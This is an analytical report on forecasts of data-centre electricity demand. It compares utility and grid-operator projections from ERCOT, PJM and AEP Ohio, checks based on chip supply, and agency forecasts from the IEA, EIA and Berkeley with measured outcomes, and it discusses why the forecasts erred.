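When a developer files a large-load request, the utility works out which new substations the site would need, what they would cost and when it could supply the power. The developer gets these findings before deciding whether to sign a contract, as London Economics International explains. The utility may include the request in its demand forecast before the developer decides, though utilities increasingly count only part of the requested power.

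Grid operators then combine the utilities' forecasts. PJM, which runs the grid in all or parts of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, asks its utilities each July to report large changes that its own model might miss. Under PJM's *Manual 19* (2026), utilities reply in September, PJM settles the adjustments by December, and it publishes the forecast in January.

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has had less freedom to reject the requests utilities submit. A 2023 state law required forecasts used to justify new power lines to include customers who have not yet signed a connection agreement. ERCOT must therefore accept a letter in which a utility officer vouches for the request, according to *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025).

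These forecasts are partly industry and partly official. Developers give the figures to utilities, which pass them to a grid operator that regulators oversee. National agencies may then use the figures in their own projections.

Requests for grid power include duplicates because developers ask several utilities to supply the same campus. PJM told the Associated Press that developers often won't tell a utility about their other requests, for competitive reasons. *Some consumers are paying to power data centers that don't exist yet* (Levy, 2025) reports that Texas now makes developers disclose any other requests they have in the state, though this would not reveal a request for the same campus in another state, such as Ohio.

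Several developers can also compete to house the same customer's servers, each asking for power on the assumption that it will win. Meta's former energy strategy director said technology companies were "getting the same project bid into them multiple times". A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times as many connection requests as data centres under construction. Power-plant developers also request more connections than they end up using. Xie and colleagues note that fewer than a quarter of the wind, solar and storage projects in connection queues have historically reached operation.

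Discounting duplicate requests can correct the national total but still leave local forecasts wrong. Suppose a developer wants one 1,000 MW campus and asks three utilities for power. If each utility counts a third of the request, the total is right, but the utility that gets the campus will have planned for 667 MW too little, and the other two for 333 MW too much.

Many utilities have little reason to look for duplicate requests, because they earn a return on what they build. If shareholders fund half of a $1 billion expansion and regulators allow a 10% return, customers pay those shareholders about $50 million a year. London Economics International points out that regulators can refuse to let a utility recover spending they consider imprudent, which limits this incentive. But if the spending looked reasonable when the utility approved it, customers bear most of the cost of an expansion built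 for a data centre that never opens.

Utilities defend their forecasts of data-centre demand. PPL Electric Utilities in Pennsylvania expects data centres to more than triple its peak demand by 2030, and its parent company's chief executive told analysts that the projects "are real". PPL says the projects in its forecast have contracts with financial commitments that often reach tens of millions of dollars. These commitments are small compared with the billions of dollars that a gigawatt campus costs, so a developer could still abandon a project.

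Some of the largest data-centre companies want stricter forecasts. In 2024, Microsoft asked Georgia's regulators to base near-term decisions mainly on mature projects with firm commitments. It said it was worried that over-forecasting would lead the utility to buy too much carbon-intensive generation.

### What ERCOT found when it checked

ERCOT has compared past requests with what happened. Large loads due to start between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, which fits the delays in the construction records. Peak demand at data centres due in those years was 49.8% of the power they had requested. Of the load that utilities had vouched for by letter and expected to start in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025.

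ERCOT used these results to set the discounts in its 2025 adjusted forecast, described in its *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025). It delays all new large loads by 180 days, whether they have a contract or only a letter. (The written forecast gives the average delay as 180 days, while Vegas and colleagues give about 220.) It then counts data centres, excluding cryptocurrency mines, at 49.8% of their requests, and cuts loads that have only a letter to 55.4% of what remains.

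If a data centre with a signed contract requests 1,000 MW from 1 January 2027, the adjusted forecast counts it as 498 MW from 30 June 2027. If the data centre has only a letter, the forecast counts it as 276 MW (1,000 × 0.498 × 0.554).

ERCOT also uses other discounts. *2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025) gives the one for planning transmission lines, and Vegas and colleagues give the one for ERCOT's own budget. The table shows how much of the 1,000 MW request remains after each discount.

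| ERCOT forecast made in 2025 | With a contract | With only a letter | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities' figures, unadjusted | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | None |
| Adjusted forecast | 498 MW | 276 MW | 180 days |
| Transmission planning | 1,000 MW | 276 MW | None |
| Budget | 498 MW | 100 MW | 365 days |

The budget forecast is for energy, so its row gives the equivalent in constant power. ERCOT funds itself with a fee on electricity use and chose cautious figures to avoid a revenue shortfall. The same request can therefore count as anything from 100 to 1,000 MW, depending partly on which mistake the planner most wants to avoid. Anyone scoring ERCOT's accuracy has to specify which forecast they are using.

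The utilities' figures implied that total Texas demand would peak at 208 GW in 2030, and ERCOT's adjustments reduced this to 138 GW, according to Utility Dive. RMI calculated that the adjustments left 37% of the large load that customers had requested for 2030.

ERCOT may have counted the same delays twice. If the projects due in 2024 were spread evenly over the year and each opened 220 days late, between 48% and 56% would have been running by February 2025, depending on the day, even though none had been cancelled. ERCOT's figure of 55.4% is within that range, so most of the missing load may have been late rather than cancelled, and the 180-day delay already allows for lateness.

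Halving data-centre requests has a similar problem. PJM assumes that a data centre takes at least three years to reach full demand. Some of the sites ERCOT measured had probably been open for only a few months, so the 49.8% figure may be too low for their later years. The newest requests may also differ from the old ones. The number of loads in the 2030 forecast that were backed only by a letter rose from 92 to 281 in one year, although partly because 17 utilities replied instead of seven.

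The unadjusted figures were too high even a few months ahead. The April 2025 forecast for that year's peak demand was 94 GW. A year later, ERCOT (2026) still gave the Texas record as 85.5 GW, set in August 2023, so the forecast was at least about 10% too high. Large loads that failed to appear may explain only part of the error, because mild weather can lower the peak and cryptocurrency mines cut their use when prices rise.

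The gap has since become much wider. In April 2026 ERCOT filed a preliminary forecast of 368 GW for 2032, over four times the record peak demand. The forecast was that high because a new state law required ERCOT to include the utilities' figures. ERCOT's general counsel told regulators that it had concerns about using the forecast for planning, Utility Dive reported.

ERCOT also published a breakdown of its queue of large-load requests that month, in gigawatts.

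| Stage | Capacity |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 |
| Study requirements met | 22 |
| Approved to start, not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Operating | 5.9 |
| Total | 445.8 |

Only 1.3% of the queue was operating, but the queue includes projects due as late as 2033. Most were not due yet, so this figure is not a realisation ratio.

In its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), ERCOT offered regulators two ways to reduce the preliminary forecast. It could calculate a new realisation rate from the computing loads that utilities had expected to start by 1 March 2026, and discount every request by the same percentage. Or it could count only the large loads from Batch Zero, a new process with its own entry criteria. ERCOT preferred Batch Zero, which would lead directly to a plan for new transmission lines.

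In August the Texas governor ordered that every data centre seeking a grid connection be audited before any could proceed, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). An audit like this can delay sound projects as well as speculative ones, and a discount based on projects from 2022 to 2024 does not reflect such delays.

### What happened when requests became costly

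AEP Ohio, a utility whose demand usually peaks at about 10.5 GW, once had requests for 30 GW from data centres. In 2025 Ohio's regulators approved new terms for these customers. Developers had to prove their ability to pay, cover non-refundable study costs, and accept exit fees if they broke their contracts. According to RMI, they then signed new contracts for 5.6 GW, 19% of the earlier requests. AEP Ohio already had 12.2 GW under contract.

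This is good evidence that cheap requests are more inflated than costly ones, because the utility stayed the same while the cost of making a request changed. It does not prove that 81% of the requested capacity was fictitious, because some developers may have taken real projects to utilities with easier terms, which would lower Ohio's total but not the national one. The contracts also run through 2035, so nobody yet knows how much of the 5.6 GW will open.

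AEP Ohio's forecast for 2030 fell by about a third, to 7.6 GW, after the new terms. The earlier forecast was therefore around 11 GW, much less than the 30 GW of requests, so the utility had either discounted many of the requests or expected the demand to come after 2030. Indiana Michigan Power introduced long-term financial commitments in the same year, and its forecast for 2030 fell by about half, to 3.2 GW.

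PJM has also begun to sort requests by how committed the customer is. In its 2026 forecast, it called a project "firm" if the customer had signed an agreement to take electric service or had committed to construction. According to PJM's *Inputs and Modeling* (2026), only firm projects can affect its capacity auctions, in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM can include other projects in later years, but at a reduced size.

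PJM also assumes that a data centre will use 70% of its final capacity unless the utility has evidence for another figure. A firm request for 1,000 MW would therefore count as 700 MW, reached over at least three years. ERCOT's adjusted forecast would count the same request as 498 MW after a 180-day delay, so PJM's figure would be about 40% larger. PJM's percentage is a default, while ERCOT's comes from measured demand at sites that may still have been filling up.

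Utilities asked PJM to include roughly 60 GW of large loads in 2030, and PJM accepted 34 GW, a cut of 43%, according to Modo Energy, an energy analysis firm. PJM's forecast of total peak demand fell by less, 1.6% for 2026, 2.6% for 2028 and 0.8% for 2031, as Power Magazine reports, and large loads accounted for only part of the change. In the same revision, PJM raised its forecast of growth over the next decade from 3.1% to 3.6% a year, according to Utility Dive. Stricter rules thus made PJM more cautious about the next few years, for which customers should already have signed contracts, but not about the 2030s.

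Electricity customers pay for forecast demand before the data centres open. In *Data-center power forecasts climb to unreachable heights*, St. John attributes the rise in PJM's capacity costs, from $2.2 billion in 2023 to $16.1 billion in 2025, to expected data-centre demand. Under the firm-project rule, speculative requests should no longer raise these costs.

Nationwide, the research firm Wood Mackenzie estimates that utilities and grid operators will commit to supplying 28% of the 1,066 GW that data-centre developers are requesting. The figure appears in *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026), by the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members don't want to pay for unused grid equipment.

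Twenty-eight per cent of 1,066 GW is 298 GW, close to the 303 GW of "high confidence" commitments to large loads that Wood Mackenzie had already counted in the first quarter of 2026 (*US data center pipeline*, 2026). The two counts may cover different customers, but their closeness suggests that the 28% largely describes promises utilities have already made, rather than the share of requested data centres that will open. BloombergNEF's main forecast is that US data centres will need 194 GW in 2035, so even if every commitment were for a data centre, about a third of the 298 GW would still be unused then.

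### Utilities' totals against market forecasts

In *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (2025), Wilson, Meyer and colleagues at the consultancy Grid Strategies added up the forecasts that utilities' planners had filed with federal regulators. In 2022 planners expected national peak demand to grow by 24 GW over five years. By 2025 they expected growth of 166 GW, including about 90 GW from data centres. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the data-centre figure was probably about 25 GW too high.

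They compared the utilities' total with two other estimates of growth to 2030. The investment bank TD Cowen had projected 65 GW from expected chip shipments, and the data firm Cleanview was tracking about 60 GW of data centres due to open before 2029. Neither estimate is a very firm benchmark. TD Cowen made its projection in mid-2024, well over a year before the utilities' total and before technology companies repeatedly raised their spending plans. Cleanview's count leaves out projects due in 2029 and 2030 and any it had not found.

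Later forecasts have moved closer to the utilities' figure of 90 GW or passed it. In 2026 BloombergNEF expected US data-centre demand to rise from about 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 118 GW in 2030, an increase of 71 GW. S&P Global expected more than 180 GW in 2030, which would be an increase of over 130 GW. The two firms may define demand differently, but 90 GW no longer looks obviously too high.

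Wilson and colleagues also found a problem in how some planners convert peak demand into energy. Load factor is average demand divided by peak demand, and the forecasts imply a load factor of 96% for new demand. Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centres, in Virginia, reported 82% for its large data centres in 2024. A data centre with a peak of 1 GW would use 8.4 TWh a year at a load factor of 96% and 7.2 TWh at 82%. Some of the difference comes from other customers, such as homes that switch to electric heating and use more power outside the summer peak. Still, a forecast could be right about peak demand and overestimate energy use.

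### Two checks against chip supply

Duplicate requests for grid power don't increase the supply of chips, so an analyst can check a demand forecast by comparing the number of chips it would require with the number manufacturers are likely to make. London Economics International did this in four steps in July 2025.

1. It added up data-centre forecasts for regions with 77% of US power demand, using the low case where there was one. Demand grew by 57 GW from 2025 to 2030, or 9.5 GW a year.
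2. It estimated the power that a data centre needs for each AI chip, including cooling and other equipment. This came to just over 1,500 watts in 2025, rising to about 1,750 watts in 2030.
3. It divided the growth in demand by the power per chip. The forecasts implied that US data centres would install an average of 5.8 million AI chips a year.
4. It estimated world supply. Starting from 3.85 million chips shipped in 2023, it assumed growth of 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year to 2028 and 7.6% a year after that.

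On these assumptions, the world would make enough chips from 2025 to 2030 to support 63 GW of new data centres. London Economics International judged the US forecasts unrealistic because their 57 GW would require 90% of those chips, about twice the US share of existing data-centre capacity.

The result depends heavily on the fourth step. London Economics International called its growth rates conservative because it chose high estimates, but those estimates were mostly for the semiconductor industry as a whole. Output of AI chips can grow much faster than the industry total if manufacturers build new lines for them or make fewer chips of other kinds. The starting figure also covered only Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and left out the chips Google designs for itself.

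Nvidia's later figures suggest that London Economics International's supply estimate was too low from the start. The estimate implies that all manufacturers together would make about 5.1 million AI chips in 2025. Jensen Huang counted 6 million through October 2025 for Nvidia's Blackwell generation alone. He was counting pieces of silicon, not packages, but London Economics International held the amount of silicon per chip constant, so its unit is also closer to a piece. Some of the 6 million may date from 2024, but the figure excludes the last two months of 2025, Nvidia's other chips and every other manufacturer.

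Construction records support the same conclusion. SynMax counted about 10 GW of US data-centre capacity opening between September 2025 and June 2026. Under London Economics International's assumptions, the chips made in those ten months would have filled less than 7 GW of data centres worldwide. The comparison is rough because some of the new buildings serve other kinds of computing and many would not have been full.

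Faster growth in chip output would reverse the conclusion. If output grew by 30% a year from 2024, meeting the same US forecasts would take about 46% of world supply through 2030, close to the current US share. At 40% a year, it would take only 43%, even with the demand total scaled up to cover the whole country. TSMC expects its AI-chip revenue to grow by 55% to 60% a year. Part of that growth will come from higher prices, but output would have to grow far more slowly than revenue for the original conclusion to hold.

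In 2026, BloombergNEF compared its main forecast, which counts the US data centres it considers likely to be built, with a second forecast based on expected deliveries of AI chips. The chip-based forecast puts US data-centre demand at 160 GW in 2030, which is 42 GW above the main forecast, and at 207 GW in 2033, which is 63 GW above it, according to Utility Dive.

BloombergNEF also acknowledged that it had underestimated the capacity installed in 2025, which was just over 47 GW, 16% above its forecast. In Texas it had expected 7.4 GW, and the outcome was about 8.9 GW. It has since raised its main forecast for 2030 by 52%, which implies that the previous edition, published in December 2025, forecast about 78 GW. Analysts can therefore discount announced projects too heavily, even in Texas, which has some of the most inflated requests for grid power.

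The two estimates based on chip supply differ mainly in how many chips they assume will be available. London Economics International estimated that world supply could support 63 GW of new data centres from 2025 to 2030. BloombergNEF's forecast implies about 113 GW of growth in the United States alone between the end of 2025 and 2030. BloombergNEF made its forecast after another year of rising orders, when chip output in 2025 had already proved the earlier estimate wrong.

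London Economics International compared chip supply with utilities' forecasts, which include projects that may be duplicates, and found too few chips to meet them. BloombergNEF compared chip supply with the projects likely to be finished and found more chips than those projects could house. Both results could hold if developers request more power than the chips could use but builders finish too few sites to house the chips. This explanation is plausible for the 1,066 GW of raw requests, which is five times BloombergNEF's chip-based figure for 2033. It is much less plausible for the 57 GW of growth that London Economics International tested, because BloombergNEF expects enough chips to support about twice that amount.

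A chip-based forecast can still overestimate US demand, because it assumes that the chips will have buildings and power and that American data centres will receive their expected share. If US sites open late, owners can store the chips or install them abroad, and some of the 207 GW would then appear later or outside the United States.

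## Agency projections of data-centre electricity use against the record

Official agencies mostly forecast how much electricity data centres will use in a year, but few countries meter that total. Most of the "actual" figures are also estimates. Researchers multiply the number of servers in use by the power each one draws, then add cooling and other overheads. An error in the later estimate can therefore make a forecast look wrong.

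### Half the grid by 2010

The first big dispute began in 1999, when the Greening Earth Society, a group funded by an organisation of coal-burning utilities, published Mark Mills's forecast of the internet's electricity use. Mills predicted that the internet's direct and indirect needs could take up to half the US grid's output by 2010 (Ross, 2026, *Galloping Growth or Dot-Com Deja Vu?*). He estimated that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity.

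Jonathan Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues replied that Mills's estimate was about eight times too high. For example, Mills had allowed 1,000 watts for a personal computer and its accessories, several times what typical machines drew. In 2001 Kawamoto and colleagues at the laboratory estimated that all US office and network equipment used 74 TWh a year, which was about 2% of the country's electricity, or about 3% with telephone networks and the manufacture of electronics included.

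The laboratory could find the mistake before 2010 because the estimate of current use was already wrong. The forecast itself is harder to assess, since almost any business activity could count as one of the internet's indirect needs. But US electricity demand grew by only 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019, according to EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026), so the predicted surge did not happen.

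The coal utilities that sponsored this forecast stood to gain from high demand for power, but they do not build or buy servers, so the forecast was not industry-sourced in the sense used here. Power-plant developers lost billions of dollars in the early 2000s when the demand they expected did not appear. Ross points out that deregulation had also encouraged them to build too many gas plants, so the internet forecasts were only part of the cause.

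### The 2007 projection for 2011

The 2007 *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prepared with Berkeley researchers, estimated that US data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006, twice as much as in 2000. Its main projection for 2011 was 107 TWh, which assumed that efficiency would keep improving at its pace at the time. If efficiency improved at the slower pace of earlier years, the projection was 125 TWh.

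Koomey estimated in 2011 that US data-centre electricity use had grown by about 36% between 2005 and 2010, instead of doubling as it had in the previous five years. The Berkeley laboratory later put the growth at 24%. By the laboratory's figures, data centres used roughly 68 TWh in 2011, so the EPA's main projection for that year, made four years earlier, was about 57% too high.

The EPA had also modelled three scenarios in which better management and equipment would cut the 107 TWh by about 20%, 45% or 55%. Actual use was 36% lower, which is within that range, but Koomey attributed the gap largely to server numbers rather than to these improvements. Companies had installed far fewer servers than the research firm IDC had forecast, and the EPA had relied on IDC's forecasts.

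The recession of 2008 and 2009 led companies to postpone buying servers. They also needed fewer, because virtualisation software let one physical machine do the work of several. Many servers had been idle most of the time while still drawing much of their full power. For example, ten such servers drawing 200 watts each would use 4,000 watts in total if cooling and other overheads doubled their consumption. If two busier servers drawing 300 watts each took over the work, and better cooling cut the overhead to half of the servers' own power, the total would fall to 900 watts.

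These savings continued for years as companies moved work from their own server rooms to large cloud data centres. Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that data centres worldwide used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, although the computing work they did grew more than sixfold. Forecasters who extrapolated from internet traffic missed these savings. In 2015 Andrae and Edler, who worked for the equipment maker Huawei, projected that data centres would use about 3,000 TWh in 2030. Even their lowest case, about 1,100 TWh, exceeds the IEA's current projection for that year.

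Such savings have limits, however. A company that has already moved the work of ten mostly idle servers onto two busy ones cannot repeat the saving, and cooling overhead cannot fall below zero. A forecaster who assumed in 2018 that efficiency would keep offsetting growth would have made a similar mistake to the EPA's, but would have forecast too little electricity use rather than too much.

### Berkeley's 2016 and 2024 studies

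Shehabi and colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory made roughly that assumption in 2016 and projected that US data centres would use hardly any more electricity in 2020 than in 2014. In December 2024 the laboratory published a new study with revised estimates for past years. The table shows the projections and the revised estimates in terawatt-hours.

| Year | 2016 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
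| 2014 | 70 | 58 |
| 2018 | | 76 |
| 2020 | 73 (projected) | |
| 2023 | | 176 |
| 2028 | | 325–580 (projected) |

The 2016 projection was closer on the level of electricity use than on its growth. Use had reached 76 TWh by 2018, slightly above the level projected for 2020. But the study projected growth of 4% over six years, and the revised figures show growth of 31% in the first four. The laboratory's starting estimate was too high, which partly offset its low growth rate. The revision also suggests that the EPA's projection for 2011 missed by more than 57%, since use in that period was probably lower than the laboratory had thought.

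After 2018, companies began installing large numbers of AI servers, which draw far more power than ordinary ones. Berkeley's 2024 study gives a range for 2028 that implies growth of 13% to 27% a year from 2023. Most other forecasts published at about the same time were lower. EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities, projected in May 2024 that US data centres would use between 196 and 404 TWh in 2030, two years later than Berkeley's range. The IEA's 2025 projection for the United States rises from about 183 TWh in 2024 to about 425 TWh in 2030. Growth at a constant annual rate between those figures gives around 320 TWh in 2028, just under the bottom of Berkeley's range.

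BloombergNEF's 2026 forecast is consistent with that range, but many other forecasts would be too. Growth at a constant annual rate from its 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 118 GW in 2030 implies about 74 GW in mid-2028, assuming the 2030 figure is for the end of the year. Running at full power all year, 74 GW would use about 650 TWh, so any average utilisation between 50% and 89% would put the total between 325 and 580 TWh. Forecasters can therefore agree on data-centre capacity and still disagree by over 200 TWh about electricity use.

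### How the IEA gets to 950 terawatt-hours

In 2025, the IEA projected that data centres worldwide would use 945 TWh in 2030, up from an estimated 415 TWh in 2024. Their use had grown by 12% a year over the previous five years. The near-term forecast of server shipments was a "key input" to the projection, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*. The 2026 update used the same approach, with shipment forecasts from the research firm Omdia. To convert shipments into electricity use, a modeller has to estimate how many old servers owners retire, how much power the servers still in use draw on average, and how much cooling they need.

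Small changes in the assumptions about server retirements and power use greatly change the projection. In the updated Base Case, manufacturers ship around 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030. Running those servers at full power for a year would take about 175 TWh, excluding cooling. But the Base Case projects that electricity use at all data centres will grow by an average of only 93 TWh a year. Retirements and servers running below full power have to account for the difference, and outsiders have little data on either.

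Growth at a constant annual rate from 415 to 945 TWh would have given about 476 TWh in 2025, about 2% below the 485 TWh that the IEA now estimates. This is an easy test because the IEA published its projection in April 2025, when over a quarter of the year had passed. The 485 TWh is also the IEA's own estimate, so an error in its assumptions about utilisation could affect both figures.

An older IEA forecast was less accurate. *Electricity 2024*, published in January 2024, estimated that data centres and cryptocurrencies together used 460 TWh in 2022 and projected that they would use just over 800 TWh in 2026, with a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh. Cryptocurrencies accounted for about 110 TWh in 2022 and 160 TWh in 2026, leaving 350 and 640 TWh for data centres. Growth at a constant annual rate would have brought data-centre use to about 550 TWh in 2025, 13% above the current estimate for that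 year. Data-centre use would have to grow by 32% in 2026 to reach 640 TWh.

Part of that error came from the starting point. Working back from 415 TWh at 12% annual growth gives about 330 TWh in 2022, so the IEA's first estimate was probably around 6% too high. The rest came from expecting growth too early. The IEA has long underestimated solar power, but it overestimated here, so a planner who routinely raised its forecasts would have made this one less accurate.

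The IEA's Base Case projection for 2030 looks more cautious. It barely changed between 2025 and 2026, although technology companies greatly increased their spending plans. It implies $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres from 2026 to 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. The largest cloud companies, old and new, had already planned $715 billion of capital spending for 2026 when the IEA updated the projection. Not all of that money goes to data centres, but the Base Case still leaves little room for annual investment to grow. This roughly flat spending resembles the flat annual additions in the old solar scenarios.

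The IEA argues for caution because the industry cannot build as fast as its spending would allow. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five. The agency expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027, and cites an estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year until then. Outsiders can check these specific constraints, unlike the hidden limits that critics suspected in the solar model. But the constraints support caution about the next two years more than about the end of the decade, since memory makers can build a new factory in about two years.

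BloombergNEF's forecast is harder to reconcile with the IEA's. At 60% average utilisation, the 71 GW of US growth that BloombergNEF expects by 2030 would add about 373 TWh a year, four-fifths of the growth the IEA expects worldwide. The United States accounted for less than half of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2024, and the United States, China and Europe together accounted for about 85%, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Either BloombergNEF's forecast is too high or the IEA's is too low, unless growth outside the United States is very slow or the new American data centres run at well below 60% utilisation.

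The IEA's projections had changed little by late 2026. In November, Euronews reported the agency's warning that data centre energy demand could double by 2030 (*Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Evans (2026, *IEA*) reports that the main scenarios in that month's *World Energy Outlook* were generally close to the previous year's.

### How Texas data centres misled the EIA

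The EIA updates its short-term forecasts every month, so its errors show up much sooner. In July 2025 it expected electricity demand on ERCOT's grid in Texas to grow by 7% in 2025 and 14% in 2026. It revised those figures to 6.0% and 15.7% in November, then cut them to 5.0% and 9.6% in December. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025) attributes the cut to how much demand from large customers had actually come online that year.

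The EIA cut its forecast growth rate for 2026 by 38%, which Ross wrongly describes as a drop in anticipated demand. Together, the revisions for 2025 and 2026 lowered the forecast level of Texas demand in 2026 by about 6%. That is still a large revision for one month, and it removed a third of the growth expected from 2024 to 2026.

Much of this error came from grid operators' projections that the EIA used. EIA's *We expect rapid electricity demand growth in Texas and the mid-Atlantic* (2025) explains that the agency feeds the monthly projections of ERCOT and PJM directly into its own forecasts. Those projections depend partly on developers' requests for power, so developers' optimism can affect an official forecast even if no one at the agency shares it.

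Delays alone can cause large errors in forecasts for a single year. If a 1 GW data centre opens in July instead of January and then runs at full power, it uses 4.4 TWh that year instead of 8.8 TWh. A forecast that assumed the January opening would be twice the site's actual use, even though the developer built all the planned capacity.

The national forecast also changed repeatedly. The table shows the EIA's forecasts, made on different dates, of growth in US electricity demand. The measures differ slightly, because some cover sales to customers and others cover generation or the load on the grid.

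| Date of forecast | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.2% | |
| November 2025 | 3% | |
| December 2025 | 1.7% | |
| January 2026 | 1% | 3% |
| February 2026 | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| June 2026 | 1.8% | 2.9% |

The January figures come from EIA (2026), and the June figures are calculated from the totals in Reuters' *US Power Use to Beat Record Highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). The forecast for 2026 has since been steadier, and the IEA also expects growth of close to 2%, but the forecast for 2027 has not steadied. In June the EIA expected consumption of 4,397 TWh in 2027, but another edition of its forecast, reported by the Arizona Daily Star, put it at 4,349 TWh. That edition mentions a pause in connecting new data centres in Texas, so it probably came after the governor ordered the audits in August. If so, the state's decision helped to cut expected national growth in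 2027 from 2.9% to 1.9%.

National totals make the EIA's forecasts look more accurate than they were for data centres, because homes, shops and factories still use most of the electricity and their demand changes slowly. In December 2025 the agency forecast consumption of 4,199 TWh for the year, according to Reuters' *US power use to reach record highs in 2025 and 2026* (2025), and the total came to 4,195 TWh. An error of 0.1% is unsurprising because less than a month of the year remained. Even in July, the agency expected national sales to grow by 2.2%, close to the 2.1% by which consumption grew, but its forecast for Texas was too high.

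Underestimating demand can be costly too. In February 2026 the EIA modelled a scenario in which demand grew 50% faster than in its main forecast in the regions with the most data-centre construction. It found that Texas wholesale prices in 2027 would be 79% higher than in the main forecast. Texas demand grew about 15% a year in the scenario, close to the growth the agency had forecast for 2026 three months earlier.

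The IEA also inherits errors from its sources, but probably different ones. Developers' requests for power have mostly been too high, while market analysts have repeatedly underestimated spending on AI servers. In the Omdia forecast behind the Base Case, shipments of AI chips grow 2.2-fold in five years, or 17% a year, whereas TSMC expects its revenue from AI chips to grow 55% to 60% a year. Rising prices and more powerful chips explain part of that gap. If Omdia's forecast is too low, the IEA's projection for 2030 could be too low even if the IEA modelled everything else correctly.

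### The EIA's outlook to 2050

The EIA estimates in its 2026 long-term outlook that data-centre servers used about 7% of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025 (*Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock*, 2026). The agency had forecast commercial sales of 1,486 TWh for that year, 7% of which is roughly 104 TWh. The server figure excludes cooling, so it does not necessarily conflict with Berkeley's total of 176 TWh for 2023.

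In the EIA's main case, servers use about 446 TWh in 2050, which implies average growth of 6% a year from 2025. The high-demand case, at 818 TWh, implies just under 9%. The EIA reports that 818 TWh is over 16 times the 2020 figure, so server use must have grown by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2025. If it kept growing by 17% a year, the rate the IEA found for the world's data centres in 2025, it would pass the main case's 2050 figure in 2035 and the high-demand case's in 2039.

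A forecast that 17% growth will last that long needs good evidence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* recounts how utilities in Washington state started building five nuclear plants in the 1970s because regional demand had grown by 7% a year for two decades. Demand then fell far short, and they finished only one. Still, growth would have to slow sharply to match even the EIA's highest case.

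The main case assumes that, after 2040, improvements beyond past trends will cut the average power draw of servers by 10% every three years, or by 27% after three cuts. Without these cuts, the main case would reach around 610 TWh in 2050, closing over two-fifths of the gap with the high case. The agency expects the gains to begin 14 years after it published the outlook, so evidence about today's chips cannot confirm them.

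### Gartner and other analysts

Market analysts' forecasts of data-centre electricity use have not been clearly more accurate than the agencies'. In November 2025 the research firm Gartner estimated that the world's data centres would use 448 TWh that year and 980 TWh in 2030. The IEA's figures are 485 and 950 TWh. The gap between them is larger for 2025 (37 TWh) than for 2030 (30 TWh). Gartner's figures start lower and end higher, so they imply growth of about 17% a year, compared with 14% for the IEA's.

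How accurate the forecasts appear will depend on whose estimate of actual use a researcher accepts. If data centres use 965 TWh in 2030 by the IEA's count, both forecasts will be within 2%. If Gartner's lower count of current use is right and the IEA's later figures have the same error, actual use would be closer to 890 TWh and Gartner's forecast would be off by 10%.

In November 2024 Gartner predicted that new AI servers would require 500 TWh a year by 2027. In 2025 it forecast that AI servers would use 93 TWh that year and 432 TWh in 2030. The two forecasts may define AI servers differently, so the size of the revision is uncertain, but the first now looks much too high.

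In 2023, the economist Alex de Vries estimated from Nvidia's likely sales that AI servers could use 85 to 134 TWh a year by 2027, which seemed high to many at the time. By Gartner's count, their use was already within that range in 2025. De Vries and Gartner both started from AI hardware, but de Vries's estimate was too low and Gartner's 2024 estimate was too high, so hardware-based estimates do not always err in the same direction.

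The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, compared projections of US demand growth to 2030 and found a gap of more than 850 TWh a year between the lowest and the highest, according to Ross. That is about a fifth of all the electricity the country generated in 2023. Some forecast in a range that wide will almost certainly be close to the outcome, and its author will be able to claim success even if the method was unsound.

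### What official surveys can't yet settle

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the United States still has no complete inventory of its data centres and their electricity use. Until recently, many utilities did not track data centres as a separate customer group. The EIA has so far run only voluntary pilot studies, and its proposed annual survey has not begun.

Even the largest companies disclose too little to fill the gap. The IEA estimates that Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, just over a quarter of its world total. Amazon did not report its share, so the agency derived it from the company's water use. None of the four had published figures for 2025 when the IEA estimated that year's total.

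Ireland's Central Statistics Office measures data-centre electricity use from meter readings. It found that data centres used 6,969 gigawatt-hours in 2024, 10% more than in 2023 and 22% of the country's metered electricity. Researchers can therefore check Irish forecasts against measured use, whereas they can compare forecasts for the United States or the world only with modelled estimates. The European Union has also begun to require operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use.

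Without such records, nobody can tell which part of a US forecast went wrong. Suppose an agency projects 300 TWh for some year and a later study estimates 250. The agency may have expected too many servers or assumed they would run harder than they did, or the later study may have missed some data centres. Each possibility calls for a different correction. Nobody can reliably separate AI's electricity use from that of other computing in the same buildings, so forecasts for AI alone are the hardest to score.

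The proposed EIA survey should capture most of the electricity that AI uses, so its first results would give forecasters a measured starting point. But unless the agency also asks for data from past years, no one will be able to check forecasts for 2024 and 2025 against a metered US total.
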